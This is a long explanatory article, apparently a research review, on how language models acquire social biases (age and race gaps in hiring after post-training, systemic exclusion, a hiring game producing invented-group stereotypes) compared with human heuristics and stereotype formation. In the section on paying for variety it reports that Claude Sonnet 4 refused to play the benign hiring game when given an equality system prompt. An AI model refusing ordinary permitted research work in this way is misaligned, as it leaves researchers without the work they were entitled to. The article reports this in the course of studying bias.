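The base models chose older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones. Post-training widened the gap by 3.6 points, to 5.7. The gap widened in eight of the ten models, most in IBM's Granite 4, where it grew from zero to 10 points. It narrowed slightly in Qwen 3.5 and Falcon H1. The researchers could follow one model, OLMo 3, through each stage of post-training. Its gap rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 9.3.

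However, post-training shrank two of the largest racial gaps. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 chose Black applicants 7.1 and 6.5 percentage points less often than white ones. After post-training, Gemma's gap was 0.2 points and Granite slightly favoured Black applicants. Across the other models, post-training barely changed the average racial gap.

Age bias may increase partly because models get better at using the CV. In the base version of Granite 4, an applicant's qualifications had almost no effect on the decision. A model whose choices barely depend on the CV can't discriminate much by graduation year. In OLMo 3, the stage that doubled the age gap also most improved the model's ability to choose the better-qualified applicant.

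### Rejected by almost every model

Someone turned down by one biased employer can usually try another. Bone and colleagues cite a large experiment in which US employers called back Black applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than white applicants on average, but the gap varied a great deal between employers. If employers all rely on models with the same bias, an applicant turned down by one may be turned down by the others for the same reason.

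The researchers call an applicant "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models choose that person less than half the time. This criterion is slightly weaker than rejection by every model. By this definition, the base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%.

Most of the increase came from models agreeing more closely on things other than race, sex and age. To separate this agreement from shared demographic bias, Bone and colleagues averaged each model's decisions over all eight versions of an applicant, which removes the demographic differences, and then compared models in pairs. The correlation between these averages rose by 0.377 with post-training, while the correlation between the models' demographic biases rose by only 0.092.

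Even unbiased models can exclude many people if they agree with one another. Suppose ten unbiased models each choose between two candidates for every vacancy. If each model decided by tossing a coin, at least nine of them would reject the same applicant about 1% of the time (11 times in 1,024). If the models always agreed, all ten would reject half of the applicants.

Bias affects which applicants the models exclude. The CVs were the same for every demographic group except for the names and graduation years, so apart from chance, differences in exclusion between groups must come from those details. Post-training raised exclusion rates for all eight groups, from between 2.9% and 8.3% with the base models to between 12.2% and 21.7%. On average, the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

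Attributing the rest to agreement about merit is partly an interpretation. Post-trained models followed qualifications more closely. How well an applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in their decisions, up from 9.3% in the base models, while demographic traits explained about 1.6%. Most of the variation remains unexplained. The models may also favor the same things for reasons that have little to do with merit, such as certain universities, whose names appeared in the profiles.

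The exclusion rate also depends heavily on the question. When the researchers asked for a rating out of ten instead of a choice between two people, exclusion rates were below 1% for the base models and between 47% and 55% for the post-trained ones. Older applicants again did worse, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the 17.3% figure.

### Do the findings conflict?

The results for age seem to conflict most directly. In OLMo 2, the score for sentences about age was 60.4% both before and after post-training, while in OLMo 3, the age gap in hiring doubled in the first stage of post-training. The comparison is loose because the OLMo 3 model is newer and has 32 times as many parameters. But even a single model could easily produce both results, because the tests measure different things. The sentences test which words a model expects to see with "old" and "young", and the hiring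 task tests how much weight it gives a graduation year of 1996 relative to a list of skills. Fine-tuning could change that weight without changing the word associations.

How much post-training appears to change a model's gender bias can depend on how the bias is measured. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked successive checkpoints of a smaller OLMo 3 model to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's sex. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's characters were women, the last increase would bring the share to about 76%. Yet the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted, so comparing occupations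 with one another would suggest that post-training had changed little.

The cause of that shift is unclear. The supervised fine-tuning examples contained only 7.7% more female words than male words, a difference Gadhia and colleagues consider too small to explain the shift.

The evidence as a whole suggests that pretraining supplies most of the associations and post-training changes how much they affect a model's answers and decisions. This would explain why the biases in the swapping experiment were nearly invisible until fine-tuning and then followed the pretrained model. The hiring study can't confirm this explanation, because comparing a base model with its post-trained version doesn't show whether pretraining had already inclined the model against older applicants. Eight models may have moved in the same direction because their developers used similar fine-tuning examples, or because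 fine-tuning brought out an association they had all learned from similar web text. Repeating the hiring test after swapping the instruction data could distinguish these explanations.

Yahia and colleagues' results don't establish their further conclusion that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining. The researchers tracked models through ordinary post-training, not through training designed to remove stereotypes, and the racial gaps in Gemma 3 and Granite 4 show that post-training can change decisions by about seven points.

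All of these models are small or mid-sized, with at most 13 billion parameters in the checkpoint study, 11 billion in the swapping study and 35 billion in the hiring study. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and outsiders can't repeat the first two experiments on them without their checkpoints.

### When to intervene

A developer who wants to weaken the associations themselves should probably start with the pretraining text. Because the bias score levels off so early, the developer may be able to compare recipes on short training runs before paying for a full one. Each recipe would need several seeds, since a difference of three or four points between two single runs could be luck. But nobody has shown that recipes rank the same after a short run as they do at the end of a full one.

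Some evidence from alignment research suggests that the effects of changing pretraining persist through post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models pretrained on text that portrayed AI differently. Those trained on more positive accounts behaved better, even after all the models had the same post-training. The experiment tested general alignment, so it only makes a similar result for stereotypes more plausible.

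For a bias in decisions, it is better to start with the stage that changes the decisions. The developer can run the hiring test after every stage, and in OLMo 3 this would have pointed to the supervised fine-tuning examples. A developer who looked only at sentence scores might have missed the problem. Fine-tuning also takes little enough computing that a developer can repeat it. Itzhak and colleagues needed five to ten days on four graphics processors for their runs, using a method that trains only a small set of added weights. But OLMo 3 also learned to judge qualifications during supervised fine-tuning, and it isn't known whether a developer can keep that ability while removing the age bias.

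Systemic exclusion is harder for any one company to address, because a developer or employer who tests a single model can't see whether other models reject the same people. Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators run a standard test on many firms' systems and measure how much their biases overlap. They also suggest that firms write their own fine-tuning data instead of relying on the same public collections. That would help if the shared bias comes from those collections, but it may do little if the bias comes from web text that nearly every developer uses in pretraining.

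## Where do human biases come from?

Language models learn from web text, which contains the biases of the people who wrote it. Some psychological explanations of these biases cover errors of reasoning in general, and others cover stereotypes about groups. They also differ on how much of a bias people inherit, pick up from others or learn from their own experience.

### Shortcuts that usually work

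In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people estimate probabilities with a few simple rules, or heuristics, which are usually useful but fail in predictable ways. They compared this to judging distance by sight. Distant objects look blurrier than near ones, so the visual system treats blur as a sign of distance. This works on most days, but in poor visibility people overestimate distances.

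One such rule is representativeness. To judge how likely someone is to belong to a category, people ask how closely the person resembles its stereotype. In the classic experiment, researchers told one group of participants that some personality sketches were drawn at random from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told a second group that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The two groups gave essentially the same probability that a given sketch described an engineer. By Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with the base rate, the odds should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.44, times as high in the first group.

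One sketch described Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and no children, whose colleagues liked him. Nothing in it suggested whether he was an engineer or a lawyer, so participants should have relied on the share of engineers they had been told was in the sample, which was 70% for one group and 30% for the other. Both groups instead put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. When participants had no sketch at all, they correctly answered 70% and 30%.

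Ignoring base rates makes even an accurate stereotype misleading. If a town has 2,000 farmers and 100 librarians, and 4% of the farmers and 40% of the librarians are shy and tidy, then 80 farmers and 40 librarians fit that description. A shy, tidy person there is twice as likely to be a farmer as a librarian, even though a librarian is ten times as likely as a farmer to be shy and tidy.

If small changes to the question made such errors disappear, the question would explain them better than how the mind works. The evidence on this is mixed. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, approved the plan for a new replication that includes the engineer experiment. One reviewer of the plan noted that earlier replications had been inconsistent, perhaps depending on how obvious it was that the sketches came from a random draw. In a related test, participants tend to rate a combination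 of two traits as more likely than one of the traits alone. When Cheng, Fong and colleagues repeated this test on 1,032 people, the error appeared again with a well-known sketch of a woman called Linda, but not with one of a man called James.

Gerd Gigerenzer, the theory's best-known critic, regards "representativeness" as a label rather than a model. He argues that it doesn't specify what the mind computes, which makes the theory too vague to refute easily.

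### When false alarms are cheap

Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, explains some biases by the costs of being wrong. A person who hears a rustle in the grass can make two mistakes. Jumping away from a stick is a false alarm, and ignoring a snake is a miss. Let p be the probability that there is a snake. Jumping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and staying has an expected cost of p × C_miss, so it pays to jump when

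p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed snake does 50, jumping at a rustle does less harm on average than ignoring it when the chance of a snake is above 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose the chance is 3% and there are 1,000 rustles. Someone who always jumps is wrong 97% of the time, but the 970 false alarms do less harm in total (970 units) than the 30 misses of someone who never jumps (1,500 units).

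In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Haselton and Nettle argue that whenever one kind of error was consistently more harmful during human evolution, natural selection favoured people who leaned towards the other kind. In one of their examples, an animal sees a shape that could be a stick or a snake. Sticks are nine times as common, but failing to flee from a snake does 50 times as much harm as fleeing from a stick. The animal should therefore flee even when a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce the shape it sees. Engineers set smoke detectors to go off too often for the same reason.

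If a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls from 50% to 20%.

The theory could therefore explain why people are quick to see a threat in strangers, but the threshold reflects only the consequences that matter to the decision-maker. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) describes an airport guard who believes that 99% of terrorists and 20% of peaceful passengers wear clothes that make them look Muslim. The guard searches everyone dressed that way. If one passenger in a million is a terrorist, the clothes raise the probability to about five in a million. Each false alarm takes a few minutes of the guard's time but humiliates a passenger, always from the same group. A rule that suits the guard can therefore be unfair to that group even if the guard's calculations are correct.

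Evidence that people lean towards the more harmful error would count against the theory, but the theory has passed some tests that could have produced such evidence. For example, it predicts that women underestimate how committed men are, because a woman whose partner deserted her after she became pregnant would have faced serious harm in the evolutionary past. Haselton and Buss found that women did underestimate men's commitment.

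But some supporters make the theory sound impossible to disprove. In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues suggest that most if not all psychological biases fit it, because the two kinds of error are almost never equally harmful. That may be true, but nobody can measure how much harm each error did to our ancestors. A researcher who estimates the harm after seeing the bias can make the theory fit a bias in either direction.

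### Does a cautious choice need a false belief?

McKay and Efferson raise a more basic objection, which is that a tendency to make the less harmful mistake is no evidence that evolution gave people distorted beliefs. Ordinary decision theory already predicts this tendency in people with accurate beliefs. A hiker can correctly believe that there is a 3% chance of a snake and still jump, even though most such jumps will be false alarms.

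A distorted belief could do harm. Research on hearing shows that people expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does. Being ready early is safer than being ready late, but knowing the true arrival time and choosing to move early would be better. Someone who overestimates the danger and also acts even when the danger seems small will move too often.

McKay and Efferson argue that biased beliefs can be useful if something prevents the brain from forming accurate ones. For example, if the brain's estimates of arrival times are going to be wrong anyway, guessing too early is safer than guessing too late. According to Johnson and colleagues, the brain may lack the information it needs or be unable to process it. A biased belief may also take less time or fewer resources to produce, or have been easier to evolve from our ancestors' brains.

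These are reasonable suggestions, but neither paper measures the resources the brain would need to form an accurate belief. To test for a biased belief, researchers have to separate it from caution, for example by paying people the same amount for every correct answer, so that neither kind of mistake loses them more money. If the bias then disappeared, it would have been in people's choices rather than their beliefs.

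### When less information predicts better

Tversky and Kahneman treated judgments that departed from probability theory as errors. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), argue that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate. They base this argument on the statistical trade-off between bias and variance.

They took London's average temperature for each day of 2000 and fitted curves to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves matched the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the temperature on other days. Simpler curves missed the pattern of temperatures over the year, while more flexible ones also fitted chance variation in the sample.

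The true curve behind real temperatures is unknown, so the researchers also invented a place whose temperatures followed a polynomial of degree 3, plus noise. A polynomial of degree 2 can't match that pattern, so it is biased, while one of degree 10 can and is unbiased. With 30 observations, the biased polynomial predicted better because the unbiased one changed so much from sample to sample.

Gigerenzer thinks the mind uses simple rules for the same reason. One of them is "take-the-best". A person using it to guess which of two cities is larger checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, they pick that city and ignore the other clues. If both or neither have one, they move on to the next clue. Averaged over 20 prediction problems, such as which of two Chicago schools had the higher dropout rate, take-the-best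 was more accurate than multiple regression, the standard statistical method. It used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

Take-the-best doesn't always predict better than other rules. In one artificial environment, it had no bias but still predicted less accurately than a version that took account of how the clues overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept this, since they claim that a rule works when it suits its environment.

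Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, challenge the idea that simple rules work well because they ignore information. They prove that take-the-best and another simple rule, which counts the clues on each side, are extreme cases of Bayesian inference, which combines data with a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data. Their method behaves like regression and relies almost entirely on the data when the prior is weak, and becomes the simple rule when the prior is infinitely strong.

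On the same 20 problems, methods between these extremes, which used all the information but gave it less weight, always beat counting clues. On a set of house prices, take-the-best beat regression when both had 20 cases to learn from, but had no advantage with 100. This suggests that simple rules do well because their built-in assumptions happen to be roughly right.

It's a strong reply, but it shows what an ideal statistician should do. A person in a hurry may have to choose between a crude rule and a badly executed sophisticated one. A bigger problem for Gigerenzer's account is evidence that people who use simple rules can be less consistent, since these rules are supposed to reduce variance. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* reports an experiment in which people who relied on heuristics had higher variance than those who reasoned more like Bayesians. One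 task can't refute the whole theory, but it shows that people can use a simple rule and still be inconsistent.

### Limited time and computation

The older explanation for mental shortcuts is that thinking takes time and effort. Suppose a right decision is worth $100 and ten more minutes of thought would raise the chance of getting it right from 80% to 83%. Those minutes are worth $3, so a person who could use them to gain more elsewhere is better off stopping. For some problems, no amount of effort will find the perfect answer. Gigerenzer and Brighton give the example of chess, which has an optimal sequence of moves that no person or computer can find.

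A recruiter with 300 applications and eight hours has 96 seconds for each. One quick way to choose is the recognition heuristic, which *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes as assuming that the option you recognise is the better one. A recruiter who uses it will favour applicants from famous universities. If people from some social groups rarely attend those universities, this will disadvantage them even if the recruiter has no opinion about those groups.

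More time should reduce a bias caused by lack of time, but Gigerenzer and Brighton cite cases in which extra time made performance worse. Experienced handball players made better decisions with less time, and expert golfers putted better when they had only three seconds, though novices did not. These are practised physical skills, so they provide little evidence about how a recruiter would use extra time.

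Limited computing power is also a poor explanation for the mistake about Dick. The correct answer was the share of engineers in the pool, which the researchers had already given participants. Participants used that number without trouble when they had no sketch to distract them.

### Stereotypes from sampling too little

A person can form a false stereotype without prejudice or unusual mental limits, even when the groups are identical. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) showed this with a game in which a player asks a member of one of four groups for help on each of 40 turns. Members of every group help 90% of the time, but the player doesn't know that.

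The researchers first simulated a player that uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing the search for better options against the use of good ones. The player keeps a record for each group. After s successes and f failures, its estimate of the group's helpfulness is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The player's estimate starts at 50% for every group. If the first person the player asks is helpful, the estimate for that person's group rises to 67%, and after a second success it rises to 75%. The other groups stay at 50%, so the player is more likely to return to the first group. After 18 successes in 20 meetings, the estimate for that group is 86%, close to the truth, while any group the player has never met is still at 50%. The player has earned as much as possible, since no group was better than the one it chose, but it wrongly believes that the others are less helpful.

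People behaved similarly. In the larger of two experiments, with 2,005 online participants, those who chose their own partners spent about 20 of the 40 rounds with their favourite group. Afterwards, they estimated that their best group helped 84% of the time and their worst 52%, a gap of 32 points. The gap was 22 points among participants whom the program paired with every group equally often. Because the researchers ranked the groups separately for each participant, luck alone would produce some of both gaps, so the fair measure of the effect of choosing is the difference between them, 10 points. In the first experiment the difference was 27 points (44 versus 17), but that comparison involved only 100 people.

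Another group watched a replay of someone else's game and made no choices themselves. Their gap was 35 points, so the lopsided sample seems to matter more than making the choices.

Tversky and Kahneman found that people seldom account for how unreliable small samples are. They asked students whether a hospital with about 45 births a day or one with about 15 would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller hospital should have about 55 such days and the larger one about 25, because small samples vary more. Only 21 of 95 students chose the smaller hospital, and 53 thought there would be little difference.

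If limited exploration causes stereotypes, they should weaken when people meet every group equally often, and in these experiments they did. The account would not explain a stereotype that stayed just as strong among people with wide and varied contact. It also can't explain why a whole society holds the same stereotype, because the group a player favours depends on the first few meetings, so different players should favour different groups. Researchers have since repeated a hiring version of the game with language models.

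### Stereotypes learned from others

People probably share stereotypes because they learn them from one another. Bai and colleagues suggest this but did not study how stereotypes pass between people or generations. Their first experiment did include a small test of hearsay, in which some participants read before playing that one group, the Rekus, were wealthy and generous to their neighbours. All four groups were equally helpful, but these participants came to see larger differences between them than participants who had read nothing.

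The simulation suggests why experience failed to correct the rumour. When the researchers gave one group a head start equivalent to nine successes and no failures, which put its estimated success rate at 91%, the player settled on that group sooner and learned less about the others. A rumour can therefore steer people towards experiences that seem to confirm it. People can also pick up a false stereotype from someone else's accurate but lopsided record, as the participants who watched a replay did.

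Neither result explains which stereotypes spread. Social dominance theory, one of the older accounts that Bai and colleagues review, holds that people adopt stereotypes that justify an existing hierarchy. Social identity theory holds that people want to think well of their own group. Both theories predict that stereotypes will serve someone's interests. If stereotypes instead come from limited exploration, they should be arbitrary.

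The text people read contains many associations they could learn. Word embeddings trained on web text contain associations between names and pleasantness, and between occupations and sex, so readers of that text are exposed to them too, though this doesn't show how much readers absorb. If stereotypes come mainly from culture, they should differ between societies and match what people hear about a group more closely than their experience of meeting its members. Finding the same stereotype in people who had never been exposed to it would be strong evidence against a cultural origin.

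### How much is inherited?

People could inherit a tendency to favour their own group, or to learn some fears more easily than others, and pick up the details from culture and experience. They can't inherit a belief about engineers or Rekus, because engineering is too recent and the Rekus are imaginary. An evolved tendency may also outlast its usefulness. Johnson and colleagues give the example of favouring one's own group, which may have evolved in small societies and now hinders cooperation in large ones.

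Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) argue in *Adaptive rationality* that real design flaws in the mind are rare. They sort apparent biases into useful shortcuts, error management (leaning towards the less harmful mistake) and artefacts of unnatural experiments. These categories overlap, and a researcher can usually find one for any given bias, so the fact that most biases fit is weak evidence that design flaws are rare.

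Direct evidence for evolved biases in belief is weaker than the popularity of error management theory suggests. Coughing is a common example of error management, since people often cough when nothing threatens them. But McKay and Efferson point out that a needless cough does little harm and disease does a lot, which is enough to explain the extra coughing without supposing that the body distorts the information it receives.

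McKay and Efferson find better evidence in studies of how men judge women's sexual interest. In a 1982 experiment, men and women secretly watched the same conversations between strangers, and the men saw more sexual intent in the women than the female observers did. The two groups can't both be right, but the female observers may have been wrong. Boys and girls also grow up with different experiences and hear different things about sex, which could give them different expectations. McKay and Efferson find Haselton and Buss's evidence against that explanation convincing, but still don't rule out socialisation.

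The "hot hand", the expectation that a run of successes will continue, may be another evolved bias. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett proposed in 2009 that it evolved because food such as fruit grows in clumps, so finding some is a sign of more nearby. They paid people to predict random sequences of hits and misses, and the participants kept predicting streaks. However, every way of guessing a random sequence earns the same on average, so predicting streaks cost them no money and may not have reflected a false belief. McKay and Efferson suggest using sequences in which hits and misses tend to alternate, so that anyone who bets on streaks would lose money. Even then, a false belief might come from a lifetime of finding things in clumps instead of from evolution.

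The evidence is also unclear on whether prejudice between groups is inherited or learned. In "minimal group" experiments, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel made famous in the 1970s, people favoured their own group even though the researchers had formed the groups arbitrarily. This could reflect an inherited tendency to take sides, or the participants may have learned from years in families, school classes and teams that members of a group look after each other.

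## How far do machine biases resemble human ones?

People and language models can pick up the same stereotypes from the same text, and both can form new ones from a few lucky or unlucky results. But the same behaviour can have different causes, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

### Bias without a stored belief

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020) that people and machines can both acquire social biases through ordinary pattern learning, without storing any belief about the group concerned.

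Johnson starts from the premise that a program can act on a stereotype that nobody wrote into it. Johnson's example is an engineer who wants to predict from age alone whether people are good with computers. To classify a new person, the program finds the five people in its records who are closest in age and takes a majority vote. If most of the older people in the records are bad with computers, it will classify a new older person the same way, even though its code has no rule about older people and only compares ages and counts votes.

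The second premise is that the records don't have to be faulty. Even a careful sample could show a difference between older and younger people, perhaps because of past discrimination.

The third premise is that a human mind could work like the program. Suppose an academic helps an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call. The academic sincerely believes that older people are as good with computers as anyone else and can't explain why she helped. She may have an unconscious stereotype, but she may also be comparing Jan with people she has met, much as the program does. A second academic also helps but never thinks about Jan's age. He knows that Jan trusts Fox News, whose median viewer is 65, and infers from this that Jan needs help.

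Johnson concludes that a bias can be "truly implicit", meaning that a person or program acts as if it held a stereotype that it doesn't represent anywhere. In later work, Johnson compares this to a chess player who thinks about each move separately and is surprised when an opponent complains that the player always brings the queen out early.

The third premise is the weakest. The first academic's behaviour fits both explanations, so the example shows only that a person could be biased without a stored stereotype. To find out whether real people are biased in this way, researchers would need a case where the two explanations predict different things. Johnson's later work suggests one. Argument should help people who think men are dangerous because they assume men share a dangerous essence, while counterexamples should help more if people perceive men as dangerous because of what they have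 seen in the media. Someone could have both biases and still have one after the other was corrected.

One could also argue that the program does store a stereotype, since it keeps a record of every person and the stereotype follows from those records. I think Johnson's practical point still holds, because there is no rule to find and delete. But a neural network compresses its examples into weights, and training might produce something that works much like a rule. Johnson thinks this is unlikely, but it would take experiments to find out.

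Johnson accepts that people and programs may differ in other ways. Human bias may by its nature involve feelings, and people may deserve blame in a way that programs don't.

Humans and machines can both be biased through proxies, which are features that correlate with group membership. A philosophy department can hide applicants' names and judge them on publications, just as a bank can delete group membership and keep the borrower's district. Women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but write only 14–16% of published papers, so judging applicants on publications still puts women at a disadvantage. Yet publications seem a reasonable criterion. Johnson concludes that avoiding proxies often makes decisions less accurate, and that no purely algorithmic solution exists.

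That trade-off is common but not inevitable. In the health-cost data, for example, dropping predictors such as past spending made the model better at finding sick patients and fairer to Black patients.

### A hiring game for people and models

A stronger comparison gives people and models the same task. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a game that psychologists had designed for people. It builds on experiments by Bai and colleagues in which players chose which of four equally helpful groups to ask for help.

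The player is a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens and one person from each group applies. The player chooses one and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. A success earns a point, and human players are paid for their points.

There are 20 jobs of four types, based on whether people see the workers as competent and as warm. Doctors count as both, lawyers as competent but not warm, childcare aides as warm but less competent, and janitors as neither. The player doesn't know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

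As in the earlier game, an early success gives the player a reason to choose the same group again. The results never discourage this, because players average 36 successful hires however they choose. Tech Brew describes the opposite case, in which a model was told that one hire had failed as a doctor. It then avoided hiring doctors from that person's group and hired people from the group as janitors instead.

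Wu and colleagues measured this sorting with a stratification index:

SI = average over games and groups of (2 − H)

H = −Σ pⱼ × log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that went to job type j. H, the entropy of those shares, measures how evenly the hires are spread. The index runs from 0, when the hires are spread equally over the four types (H = 2), to 2, when they are all in one type (H = 0).

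| Player | Stratification index | A split of one group's hires that gives roughly this score |
|---|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 | 50%, 25%, 15%, 10% |
| People | 0.84 | 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 | 85%, 15%, 0%, 0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 97.5%, 2.5%, 0%, 0% |

Random assignment doesn't score zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely fall evenly across the four job types by chance. The models' average score is about 65% higher than the human score. Qwen 2.5-72B came closest to people, scoring 0.89 when it wrote out its reasoning first.

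In every model family, newer and larger models sorted the groups more. When asked for an answer without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79, more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's score. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test for stereotyping, also tended to sort more in the game. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, which usually helps but backfires when the results are random. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the trend may have changed since.

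The older models are not necessarily fairer, however. The index measures how differently a player treats the groups across job types, so a consultant who hired only Tufas for every kind of job would show no sorting. Claude 3 Haiku's score was below that of random assignment. The model may have rotated carefully between the groups or largely ignored the results.

### Are the stereotypes really new?

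Wu and colleagues used invented groups so that models couldn't rely on stereotypes from their training text. They also measured how much each group's jobs varied between separate games. The score is zero if a group's jobs never change. If a model confined each group to one job type but picked that type at random in each game, the score would be 0.75, because a group's job type would differ between any two games three quarters of the time.

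The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. The researchers conclude that the stereotypes mostly arose during the game, from chance successes and failures. That seems right for most models, but it is less clear for the ones that sorted most. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the groups almost completely separate but scored only 0.30 when it answered directly. With such strong sorting, this score means that a group ended up in the same job type in about two thirds of pairs of games, instead of a quarter. For o3, which scored 0.48, the figure is about half.

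Some of their sorting therefore probably came from something that stayed the same between games, such as the order in which the prompt listed the groups or possibly the sound of the names. When Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before answering, its score rose to 0.61, so it still sorted the groups but largely without the fixed pattern.

### Paying for variety

The most effective remedy was to reward exploration. Wu and colleagues told the models that the mayor would pay a bonus on top of the point for each success:

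bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from the same group for that type of job)

Suppose a model has already hired two Tufas for jobs like a doctor's. Hiring a third would earn an expected 0.9 points for success and a bonus of 0.33, or 1.23 in total. Hiring someone from a group it hasn't yet hired for those jobs would earn the same 0.9 points and a bonus of 1, or 1.9 in total. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini sorted the groups less than random assignment did, and less than people did when offered the same bonus.

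A model can earn this bonus by alternating between the groups, without learning that they are equally good. Alternating is enough if the aim is to distribute jobs fairly. But Wu and colleagues accept that rewarding diversity can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups differ in something relevant, such as education.

General appeals to fairness sometimes reduced sorting, but by much less than the bonus did. The researchers told some models to "try to be fair", gave others a system prompt about valuing equality, and described Toma City to others as a place that valued diversity. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when given the equality prompt.

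Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more random by spreading probability more evenly over the possible answers. Raising it to 1.5 had no significant effect on sorting in three of the four models tested. An increase of this size changes strong preferences only slightly. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers that to about 96%. Written reasoning also reduced sorting only slightly in most models, and often not significantly.

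Lowering everyone's chance of success to 10% worked better, because most first hires then failed and gave the model a reason to try another group. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 with reasoning but stayed at 1.23 without it. Real jobs are seldom this hard to fill. When the researchers instead used GPT-4o's own estimates of the share of people who could do each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o scored 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

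Giving the models more information about the candidates also lowered the index. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Wu and colleagues think the models responded to how relevant the information was. But tattoo shape alone lowered the index by 0.44, about as much as age alone (0.43), so relevance can't be the whole explanation. The models may also have begun sorting people by age or education instead of ethnicity, which the index wouldn't show because it tracks only the ethnic groups.

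The researchers then made the groups differ, giving each a 90% chance of success in its best type of job and a 75% chance in its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group for a type of job 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

This test is hard because, with ten vacancies of each type and four groups, even a consultant who tried every group equally often would see only two or three results for each combination. That consultant would name the best group about a third of the time, or about 39% of the time with 80 rounds. The models didn't improve at all when they had 80 rounds, which suggests that they were still exploring too little to learn from the extra rounds.

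### Models that pass the direct test

A model can also avoid prejudiced answers to direct questions and still associate groups with stereotypes. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to study something similar in people. Participants quickly sort words or pictures using two keys, and many are slower when two categories that go against a stereotype, such as women and science, share a key, even if they reject the stereotype when asked.

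Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted this idea in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They replaced timed responses with a word-pairing task in which models assigned, for example, words about home and work to a man's or a woman's name. Models that gave egalitarian answers to direct questions still tended to pair the words in stereotyped ways.

A forced choice can exaggerate a weak association, though. If a model gives the man's name a probability of 52% for each of ten words about work, and always writes the more likely answer, it will assign him all ten, which shows which name the model favors but not how strongly. The hiring experiments in which employers or models choose between whole applications are better evidence of how much an association matters in practice.

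According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), many models still show significant bias on indirect tests after being trained not to express it openly. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this bias, but only selectively. Similarly, the academic who couldn't explain why she helped Jan sincerely believed in equality, but that belief didn't determine what she did. Asking her or the models about the stereotype directly would miss the bias.

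For models that write out their reasoning, the number of tokens they produce before answering is a closer equivalent of reaction time. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025), Messi Lee and Calvin Lai found that such models tended to use more tokens on material that contradicts a stereotype than on material that fits it, much as people take longer over contradictory material.

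But the extra tokens may have little to do with social groups. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a question, and tend to keep reflecting for too long when their later reasoning conflicts with it. A pairing that contradicts a stereotype could set off the same process because it's unusual. Researchers could test this by comparing such pairings with equally unusual ones that have nothing to do with people, such as fruit and machinery. If models used as many extra tokens on those, the social content wouldn't be the cause.

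### The same behaviour from different causes

Some machine biases are copied from human decisions. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program based on a careful study of how staff chose. The program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. It was biased against the same groups as the staff because it was modelled on their choices, but it had none of their reasons or feelings.

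Language models can imitate people's behaviour even when it contains no bias to copy. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied social proof, the tendency to treat other people's choices as evidence of what is good. Following a crowd into a restaurant can be sensible if the diners chose it, but not if someone assigned them to it at random. In four studies, ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what people had done even when the reports clearly contained no information about those people's preferences.

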